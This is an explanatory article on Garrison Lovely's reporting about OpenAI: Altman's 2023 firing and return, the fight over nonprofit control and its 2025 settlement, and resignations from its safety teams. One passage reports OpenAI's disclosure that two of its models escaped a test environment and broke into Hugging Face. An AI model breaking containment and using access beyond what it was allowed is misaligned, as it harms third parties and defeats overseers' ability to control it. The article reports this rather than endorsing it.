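# Garrison Lovely on OpenAI's safety departures, whistleblowers and governance failures

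## Garrison Lovely's work on OpenAI and how the company was set up

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, New York, who writes about the economics and politics of artificial intelligence. Since 2024 much of his work has been about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He has covered the departures of its safety staff, the exit contracts that discouraged former employees from criticising it, and its managers' effort to weaken its founding charity's control over it. Most of that reporting appeared in his newsletter, *Obsolete*, and in 2026 he published a book with the same title.

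According to The Nation's *Garrison Lovely* (2023), an author page last updated in September 2026, he has also written for *The New York Times*, *Nature*, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*, and the Pulitzer Center named him in 2025 as an AI journalist worth following. He has also been a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, according to his publisher's biography, OR Books' *Garrison Lovely*.

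### From McKinsey to artificial intelligence

Lovely's first big story was about his employer, the consulting firm McKinsey. In 2015, aged 21, he interned there on a project to reduce violence at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail. He joined full time the next year, and in January 2017, shortly before President Trump took office, the firm offered him a project at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. Trump then ordered ICE to hire 10,000 more deportation officers, and Lovely had to model how it could do so. When he and his colleagues objected, a senior partner told them that the firm "does execution, not policy". Lovely considered leaking to a newspaper but decided that nothing he had would make a difference.

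He first wrote about McKinsey anonymously, in Current Affairs' *McKinsey & Company* (2019). He went public four years later with *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (Lovely, 2023), a cover story for *The Nation*. He wrote that he had waited because he was ashamed of the work, he feared a lawsuit or a smear, and the nonprofit where he then worked had several McKinsey alumni around it. In his experience, the firm's stated "obligation to dissent" gave consultants no means of changing a project. He concluded that McKinsey "won't truly reform itself, because it neither needs to nor wants to", and he later said much the same of AI companies.

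Lovely told readers that some of his McKinsey account rests on his memory alone because former colleagues would not talk. In *Has McKinsey Tried To Kill Me Yet?*, he reported with some surprise that *Le Monde diplomatique* had translated the account into French and Spanish. A conservative reply in National Review (2023) granted that he got some things right but faulted left-wing criticism of the firm in general.

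Lovely turned to AI after ChatGPT came out, though he hesitated because he has no technical background. He told the editor Nathan J. Robinson in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* that he changed his mind because too much of the existing coverage either rehashed press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand. He went on to write the January 2024 cover story of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he says he spent five months on it and interviewed three dozen people, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the AI ethics researcher Deborah Raji.

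The article described three camps: people who fear that AI could end humanity, people who think that fear distracts from present harms such as discrimination, and people who want development to go faster. Lovely thought the quarrel between the first two hid a more important division between people who want AI to earn more money and people who want it to be "more human".

### Why he distrusts safety promises

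In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Lovely (2024) described companies that believe they are in a race, have no workable plan for understanding what they build, and cut corners on safety to win market share. He explained his reasoning more fully to Robinson later in 2024. Powerful systems that act on their own are profitable, he argued, while safety work takes money and time. Companies will fund safety work that customers notice, since a chatbot that says something racist is bad for business. Research on how to control a system more capable than its makers brings no such return. To do it properly, a company would have to give up a large share of its computing power and its best engineers, and it would fall behind any rival that declined to do the same.

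At the time, the United States governed advanced AI mostly through voluntary commitments. Companies promised to test their models, secure them and share them with government agencies before release, but faced no consequences for breaking these promises. Lovely gave the example that a company could find in testing that a model was dangerous, then run different tests until one made it look safe, and an employee who told the public would have no legal protection. His main real-life example was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company promised a large amount of computing power when it announced the team, then dissolved within a year.

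Someone senior at an AI company also told Lovely that voluntary commitments work well enough until a company gets very close to human-level AI, then fail because the incentive to be first is so strong. Lovely named neither the person nor the company, and he was paraphrasing in conversation. The remark is a forecast from somebody who presumably knows the pressures at first hand, not a report of a particular broken promise. It is also hard to test, because if promises fail only near the end, good behaviour beforehand counts for little against the theory. Supporting the theory therefore requires cases in which commercial pressure demonstrably led a company to break a specific commitment. Lovely's OpenAI reporting is of interest largely for whether it supplies such cases.

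The industry usually replies that no sensible company would release something disastrous. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, said in a debate with Bengio: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." This argument is somewhat persuasive when the harm falls on the seller. It is less persuasive when the risk is spread over everybody, because the company keeps all the profit and bears only a small part of the loss. It is even less persuasive when the company's leaders think a competitor will build the product anyway.

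Lovely puts only part of the blame on capitalism. He told Robinson that commercial competition had driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, including between states. A government laboratory racing a foreign one would be under the same pressure. He therefore wanted domestic regulation that could lead to an agreement between the United States and China, a prospect he called "utopian in some sense".

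### His politics

Lovely is openly on the left. He has described his student self as a would-be "leftist firebrand", and in June 2019 police arrested him and 35 others for blocking traffic outside an ICE detention centre in New Jersey. He wrote in *Jacobin* partly to persuade socialists that they were giving up their say over AI by refusing to take future systems seriously.

Lovely's views on AI have hardened since 2024, when he was asking for legal liability and whistleblower protection. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, published in April 2026, he admitted that he had been looking for proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, and said the only adequate answer was to stop building machines meant to replace human labour. His September 2026 article for *The Nation* is titled "Freeze AI!"

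Lovely came to regard OpenAI's central aim as illegitimate. This is more relevant to which stories he pursues and how he frames them than to whether a letter he quotes is real. He also criticizes others in the AI debate. In May 2025 he published an exclusive accusing OpenAI's rival Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments, and in June 2026 he used leaked OpenAI financial data to argue against Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics who call AI a bubble.

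### The pieces on OpenAI

Lovely's newsletter has separate archives for original reporting and analysis. The list below uses his labels for newsletter posts and treats his newspaper and magazine essays as opinion.

| Date | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Guest essay in *The New York Times* on whistleblower protection | Opinion |
| 23 October 2024 | Resignation of Miles Brundage and end of the AGI readiness team | Original reporting |
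| 10 February 2025 | Elon Musk's offer of about $100 billion for control of OpenAI | Original reporting |
| 6 March 2025 | A court decision in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI | Original reporting |
| 15 April 2025 | Departure of a senior official for catastrophic risk | Original reporting |
| 17 April 2025 | The plan to end nonprofit control | Original reporting |
| 23 April 2025 | Open letter from former staff and Nobel laureates to regulators | Original reporting |
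| 5 May 2025 | Predictions about OpenAI's revised plan | Analysis |
| 17 May 2025 | A previously unreported OpenAI letter about the board's powers | Original reporting |
| 28 October 2025 | Regulators' approval of the restructuring | Analysis |
| 4 August 2026 | *TIME* essay on OpenAI models that hacked another company | Opinion |
| 2 September 2026 | Reports that OpenAI had broken a research taboo | Analysis |
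| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI's ties to the political fund Leading the Future | Analysis |

The articles labelled "original reporting" vary in how much new information they contain. For the 17 May 2025 article, Lovely had a document that nobody had reported. His pieces on Musk's bid and the court decision interpret public events, the second with help from legal experts. After October 2025, nearly everything he wrote about OpenAI was commentary, and his book was taking up his time.

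### The book *Obsolete*

*Obsolete* came out in September 2026 from OR Books and *The Nation*, some months later than planned. It covers the whole AI industry, and none of its eighteen chapter titles mentions OpenAI. The company figures in the argument mainly through its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Lovely takes this definition literally. He says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to build a machine that produces labour itself, and he calls the attempt the "Obsoleting Project". His interviewees include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee.

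The book also fits his older thesis into a broader account of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Lovely argues that this problem is economic and geopolitical as well as technical and ethical, because unregulated competitors will do only as much alignment work as helps them compete, and fear of foreign rivals will reduce that amount further. He applied the argument to OpenAI in August 2026, after the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, he acknowledged that the details of the models' instructions were still unclear, but argued that better containment would not address the main question, since the public had never agreed to the building of such machines.

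Reviewers have mostly liked Lovely's book. *Publishers Weekly* called it "a disquieting debut". In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Christopher Webb noted that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy, while other recent authors start with the workers themselves. Webb thought the book's central accusation might sound tendentious until one remembers how openly the companies state their ambition. The book also appeals to some readers outside the left. Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist and fellow of the conservative Manhattan Institute, recommended it to sceptics.

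Much of the other praise comes from the promotional site for Lovely's book *Obsolete* and deserves less weight. The writer Luke Kemp, who called it the best book he had read on AI, was on a panel of early readers that Lovely jokingly described as "people I know". The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose endorsement appears on the publisher's page, was interviewed for the book.

The sharpest dissent came before publication, in an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Its writer cast Lovely as a "prophet" on one side of a false choice between humans and machines, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on the other. The writer argued that AI is already in wide use and that people will decide its meaning by the uses they design. This is a little unfair to Lovely, who thinks deep learning (the technique behind today's AI) is "incredible" and objects to its owners and purposes.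 The two still disagree about whether people in general or a handful of companies are making those decisions.

### How OpenAI was set up

To address that worry, OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a charity whose purpose, as Malik (2023) recounts, was to develop AGI for the benefit of "humanity as a whole". A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case was very broad.

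Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI's research came to need, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm to take investors' money. Investors in this capped-profit company could earn returns up to a limit, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

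The cap would limit investors' returns only if the company became one of the most valuable in history. Otherwise, investors would do as well as they would anywhere else. The founders were thinking of that extraordinary case. If a machine could do most paid work, its owners might collect a large part of the world's income, and the cap was supposed to send that surplus to the public. Lovely was sceptical. Discussing his *Jacobin* article on the radio programme This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, he pointed out that OpenAI claimed it would share the money with the world but that no mechanism existed to make sure it did.

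OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the capped-profit company through a management company that the nonprofit wholly owned, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who described a board "with no financial interest" that "was supposed to look out for humanity". Altman held no equity in the company either. He used to cite the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI, telling Bloomberg in the summer of 2023: "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

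OpenAI gave such power to people with no stake in its profits partly because the charity came first. It created the business to serve its own ends, so nobody had to persuade existing shareholders to give anything up. The founders also thought the product might be catastrophic. Lovely recalled in *Jacobin* that, months before OpenAI began, Altman had said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that some great companies would come of it first. The directors of a normal company answer to investors, who would be entitled to ask why a profitable model was being withheld. OpenAI's directors could refuse a release or a deal if they judged it bad for humanity, and investors had agreed to those terms when they put in their money. The arrangement also helped recruitment by giving researchers who feared AGI a reason to help build it.

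The documents could not determine how much power the board would have in practice once the business had grown. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion in investment and computing resources, and OpenAI's valuation had reached $80 billion, according to The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. OpenAI's employees held equity whose value depended on continued growth. When the directors dismissed Altman that month, they could legally act against the interests of both Microsoft and the employees, but they could not run the company without them.

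## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and the fight over nonprofit control

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sam Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked him to join a video call. Sutskever read out a statement telling him that he no longer worked for the company. Four of the six directors backed the decision: Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. The other two were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In public, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft learned of the plan moments beforehand.

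Altman flew home to San Francisco and gathered advisers and lawyers in his house. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Thrive, the investment firm behind the deal, put it on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Meanwhile, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever later confirmed this in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

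At around 3 a.m. on Monday, New York time, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new research lab there and that every OpenAI employee could have a job at it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the offer unless the board reinstated Altman. Early on Wednesday, OpenAI announced his return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft took a nonvoting seat to avoid being surprised again.

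### Lovely's account in *Jacobin*

In his *Jacobin* cover story, Lovely rejected the popular explanation that directors close to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could end humanity, had fired Altman for commercialising OpenAI's models too aggressively. He wrote that the directors had acted out of "fundamental mistrust" of Altman, not "immediate concerns about AI safety". He took Altman's return as proof that money could overcome a structure designed to resist it, and agreed with *The Atlantic* that "the money always wins".

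Lovely relied on other reporters for evidence of the mistrust. *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the decision followed a slow loss of trust rather than any single incident, and *The New Yorker* had reported that some directors found Altman manipulative. A safety researcher who had left OpenAI for Google DeepMind wrote publicly that Altman had lied to him on various occasions.

The most concrete episode concerned an academic paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023. It praised Anthropic for staying out of the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. Altman thought the paper was unfair to OpenAI and, according to the reports Lovely used, tried to get her off the board by dishonest means.

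The second half of his argument depends on how the staff letter, the share sale and Microsoft's offer worked together. Because Thrive had paused the share sale, employees would probably lose a large payout if Altman didn't return. Microsoft's offer let them threaten to resign with little risk of unemployment. If the board had held out, it would therefore have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees.

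OpenAI's lawyers had told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for calling the staff's loyalty a "cash grab". In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Lovely (2025) quotes a former employee who had signed the letter and told him this was "a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the person wrote, recalling many conversations about what the firing would do to the share sale.

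The same person said that many colleagues did not really trust Altman and signed because they thought the alternative was "the company dying". Sutskever similarly testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, told the jury that she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Thrive and Microsoft had made OpenAI's survival depend on Altman, which gave even people who distrusted him a reason to want him back, so the staff did not simply sell out the board.

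### What the directors later said

In May 2024, Toner gave her first long interview about the firing. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she denied a technical advance had frightened the directors. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to push her off the board, at a time when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

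The April and May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put much of this on the record. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quoted Toner's video testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, only a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported McCauley's account of the alleged lie about Toner, in which Altman misled another director about McCauley's position on removing Toner. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

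Sutskever, whose evidence went back furthest, said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled a document on Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" at the board's request. Reuters reported that it was 52 pages long. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose April 2026 account Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #16*, described some seventy pages of internal messages and other documents, probably because they also counted material about Brockman. Sutskever had sent the document to the other directors as disappearing messages. By the time he testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had little to gain from damaging the company.

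Lovely's claim about mistrust, made within weeks of the events, has therefore held up well. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, also concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had caused it. The firm did not think Altman's conduct required his removal.

### Whether mistrust was a safety concern

Mistrust of Altman and concern about safety overlap, because some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety. In his memos, Sutskever accused Altman of deceiving executives and directors about internal safety protocols. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

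Molo put that allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on charities. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo's facts were true, and the court never ruled on them. Honesty mattered so much to this board because the directors did not test models themselves. They relied on Altman to tell them whether somebody had, and could not use their power to stop a release if they did not know what the tests had shown.

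A director could therefore have thought Altman was a danger without fearing any existing model. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that the way Altman behaved did not help OpenAI reach any ambitious aim, and he counted building AGI safely among those aims. Lovely's word "immediate" allows for such concerns. His sentence is accurate if it means that no frightening discovery prompted the vote, but readers could easily take it to mean that the directors were not thinking about safety at all.

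### The case against the board, and Altman's side

People who believe the directors can still fault how they acted. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" and testified that he "never got clarity" about the supposed lack of candour. The board said little, on legal advice. This left Altman's advisers free to tell the press that effective altruists had staged a coup, and gave employees no reason to accept losing their chief executive and their payout.

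The board also planned poorly. Sutskever had spent a year gathering evidence, yet he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not at first know about Microsoft's offer to hire the staff. He was "not excited" about the Anthropic merger. Murati had supplied material for his memos but then signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Lovely says little about these mistakes and treats the outcome as a victory for money, but the board might have kept more of the staff if it had prepared its explanation and won over a few senior managers beforehand. It is hard to know whether that would have been enough against Microsoft and Thrive.

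Altman denies being dishonest. He told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him saying there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He has attributed much of the criticism to an old habit of avoiding conflict. But he has acknowledged a weakness in OpenAI's structure. On an earlier podcast, California Insider reported, he said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure".

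Lovely wrote in *Jacobin* that the OpenAI firing "wasn't Altman's first", because Paul Graham had removed him in 2019 as head of Y Combinator, the start-up investment programme Graham co-founded. Altman has said in public and in depositions that nobody fired him from Y Combinator. Graham says publicly that he wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that he and his colleagues had no legal power to dismiss him, only "moral pressure". Farrow and Marantz report that Graham privately told colleagues Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Keach Hagey's 2025 biography, *The Optimist*, reports that senior staff at Altman's first company, Loopt, twice asked its board to replace him, though a director denied that these attempts were serious. There is a good case that Altman left Y Combinator under pressure, but Lovely should have included Altman's denial.

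### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors had seen a charity's directors dismiss the head of an $86 billion company without consulting them. When they invested another $6.6 billion in October 2024, they obtained the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. In December, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

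Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, asked a federal court to block the change. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused him a preliminary injunction, and most headlines reported a defeat. Lovely wrote that the ruling was bad news for OpenAI. The judge had called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning a binding duty to use the money for the stated purpose. She wrote that if they had, and the trust was breached, the balance of fairness would favour Musk. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Lovely that this was "a big win for Musk", and a former OpenAI employee put Musk's odds of success at "definitely over 75%" if he had standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

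Joseph Grundfest of Stanford gave a similar but more cautious reading of the ruling in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), saying that there "might well be" a trust and a serious flaw in the plan. His reading is closer to what the judge wrote. She assumed that a trust existed and that OpenAI was breaching it in order to weigh which side would suffer more from an injunction, and she did not predict that Musk would win. Lovely more usefully observed that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, clearly had standing and could go to court themselves.

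The campaign soon turned to the attorneys general. In April, Lovely covered Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. Handing control to a business might help OpenAI build AGI faster, but the letter argued that the attorneys general had to ask whether it would make the result better for the public. A separate coalition of California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) explained that the coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving its assets to a for-profit subsidiary.

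On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Lovely doubted that much had changed. Twelve days later he published his one real document scoop on the restructuring, a 13-page letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, had forwarded it to him. The lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit could remove the new company's directors, but acknowledged that those directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the mission, whereas under the existing operating agreement the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Lovely added that no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its purpose.

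Lovely's headline, as listed in his *Original reporting*, was that OpenAI had "admitted" its board was "about to have a lot less power". The lawyers said the nonprofit would control the new company "just as" it had the old one, and Lovely inferred the loss of power from the legal duties they described. His inference was sound, and SoftBank's finance chief had already told investors that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective, although it had negotiated the right to withdraw $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

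OpenAI's main defence was that it needed the money. Its lawyers wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent rounds because of the governance structure. Lovely thought this contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but a round can attract more money than it needs while other investors stay away. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, objected more convincingly that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly discourages anyone from investing. The lawyers also suggested that critics were echoing Musk and other competitors. Not for Private Gain replied that it had no funding from any competitor and that none of its signatories worked for one.

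### The October 2025 settlement

On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, subject to 20 conditions. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct management | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors, can remove them, can halt a model's release |
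| Right to govern AGI | Nonprofit's | None | None beyond the powers above |
| Attorneys general's reach | All that the nonprofit controlled | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, no profits above the caps | 26% (about $130 billion), plus a warrant for more shares |

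The most valuable concession concerns safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs that committee and does not sit on the company's board.

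He was also the only person who sat on just one of the two boards. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Lovely cited former employee Page Hedley's point that the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors means little when the directors would be dismissing themselves. Under the settlement, the nonprofit needs only two directors who are not on the company's board, and it has a year to meet that requirement. Lovely also argued that four of the company's eight directors might not be independent, because Altman is an employee and the other three run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) had already called a repeat of November 2023 possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice.

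Lovely made one mistake about these powers. He wrote that only the nonprofit could appoint and remove directors, but other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If votes are proportional to shares, this would require the support of about nine-tenths of the stock outside the nonprofit's 26 percent. That would be difficult to get, but investors might try if a director delayed a profitable model.

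Lovely called the removal of the profit caps "an enormous loss". Whether he is right depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time of the settlement, so the nonprofit's old 2 percent would have come to about $10 billion, far less than its new 26 percent stake. The caps would have mattered if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. Using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions, Lovely considered a company worth $30.9 trillion. The caps would have sent the overwhelming majority of that value to the nonprofit, while a 26 percent stake would give it about $8 trillion. The nonprofit's warrant adds an undisclosed amount if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but it also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed over caution.

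Such figures are guesses about a future economy, but Lovely argued that investors would not have fought to remove the caps unless they saw some chance of reaching them. Altman said the old arrangement made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", and that OpenAI wanted a simpler structure in which everyone held stock. Taylor, by then the board's chair, said the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

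Lovely scored his own forecasts from May. He had correctly predicted that the caps would be removed and that investors would not demand their money back. He had expected the nonprofit to receive tens of billions of dollars, but it got $130 billion because OpenAI's valuation had risen so much. He had also predicted that the nonprofit would spend much of the money on OpenAI's own services for charities and governments. OpenAI has instead promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, with no timetable.

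Lovely concluded that the outcome was "a political, not a legal, question". Legal experts had repeatedly told him that OpenAI had to prove the change would advance its mission, but the attorneys general were elected officials facing a very powerful company that had reportedly considered leaving California. His view has some merit, although the same officials had rejected OpenAI's first plan and won real concessions on the second. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator with Not for Private Gain, had told Lovely in May that the revised plan was "a far cry" from direct control. In November, Whitmer told 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that there was "a real opportunity for this to go well", depending on what the boards did.

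Musk's suit was the remaining threat, and by the trial he wanted Altman removed and up to $150 billion for the nonprofit. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its dealings without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more.

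The jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, 18 May 2026, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. Lovely's source had thought that claim very likely to succeed.

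## The departures from OpenAI's safety teams

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

This was a fixed amount, so the team's share would shrink as the company's computing power grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, it owed the team 20. If its total reached 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 would be 2 percent. OpenAI published no schedule, so an outsider could not tell after ten months whether it was behind.

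Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that its Superalignment team did not get the 20 percent of computing power it was promised. A team member told TechCrunch that OpenAI often turned down requests for even a fraction of that share, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the 20 percent. Leike put it more mildly, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, and within days the company had dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI's AGI would be safe and good for people. Leike was much blunter. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him saying that he had long disagreed with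 the leadership about the company's "core priorities" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. Altman publicly agreed that there was a lot more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it.

Lovely did not break this story, but it is the closest example in his OpenAI coverage of the kind of case that would support his theory, in which commercial pressure leads a company to abandon a specific promise. OpenAI had made a public, quantified promise, and it closed the team with more than three years left. The evidence that it did so because of products comes mainly from Leike, who was in a good position to know but was also a manager whose requests had lost out. OpenAI could argue that the remaining computing power was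 not yet due, or that other teams used it for the same research, but it would have to publish its figures to make either argument convincing.

### Miles Brundage and the quiet exit

Five months later Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left after more than six years at the company. OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, as he left. In The Obsolete Newsletter on 23 October 2024, Lovely called the news another sign that "OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead".

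Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor its rivals were ready for AGI, and that "the world is also not ready". He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that not being ready now is different from not being on track to be ready in time. Lovely quoted this qualification in full but found it "less than reassuring".

Brundage said he left because he wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry and thought he would have more influence and independence at a nonprofit. He also said he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's policies on them. OpenAI had offered to support his new work.

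Lovely suspected that there was more to Brundage's departure. OpenAI was then trying to become a more conventional company, and Brundage had written in 2019 that its nonprofit structure was part of what attracted him. Lovely also took Brundage's remark about publishing to mean that OpenAI "was policing his publications too harshly", and connected it with Altman's anger at Helen Toner's paper. That reading is harsher than Brundage's own words support. Brundage did openly disagree with Altman about China. He wanted cooperation on safety and warned that a race would encourage companies to cut corners.

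Lovely then proposed a reason why an unhappy safety researcher who still has some hope for OpenAI might leave politely. Saying on departure that OpenAI neglects safety puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it will also discourage other safety-minded people from applying. Losing those applicants does little harm if the leadership will never change its mind, because they would have achieved nothing. If the leadership might still listen, losing them could do real damage, especially if AGI is only a few years off and few laws apply to it.

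Lovely found what he called "indirect evidence" for this in Brundage's comment that culture is particularly important at AI companies because regulation leaves so many decisions to their staff. In his farewell message, Brundage told colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared about the mission, and that working there was "an incredibly high impact opportunity, now more than ever". This also fits, but a contented person would write the same things. He also told them that people usually overestimate the downsides of raising concerns, which would be an odd thing to say if he felt silenced.

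The theory is hard to test because a friendly goodbye is equally consistent with satisfaction and with despair that the person was too tactful to express. Better evidence would be private memos from the time, or later statements that are much sharper than the farewell and explain why the author held back. The theory would look weaker if people who left quietly gave the same mild account under oath, or years later when they had nothing to lose. They may also have been polite for simpler reasons, such as equity in the company, hopes of working with it again and the exit contracts many employees had signed.

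When Leike left, he attacked OpenAI in public but told its employees that he believed they could change the culture, so he spoke out despite having some hope for the company. Sutskever's warm farewell gave no hint of the distrust he later described in court. A polite exit can therefore hide serious doubts, though his reasons for being polite may have had nothing to do with future recruits.

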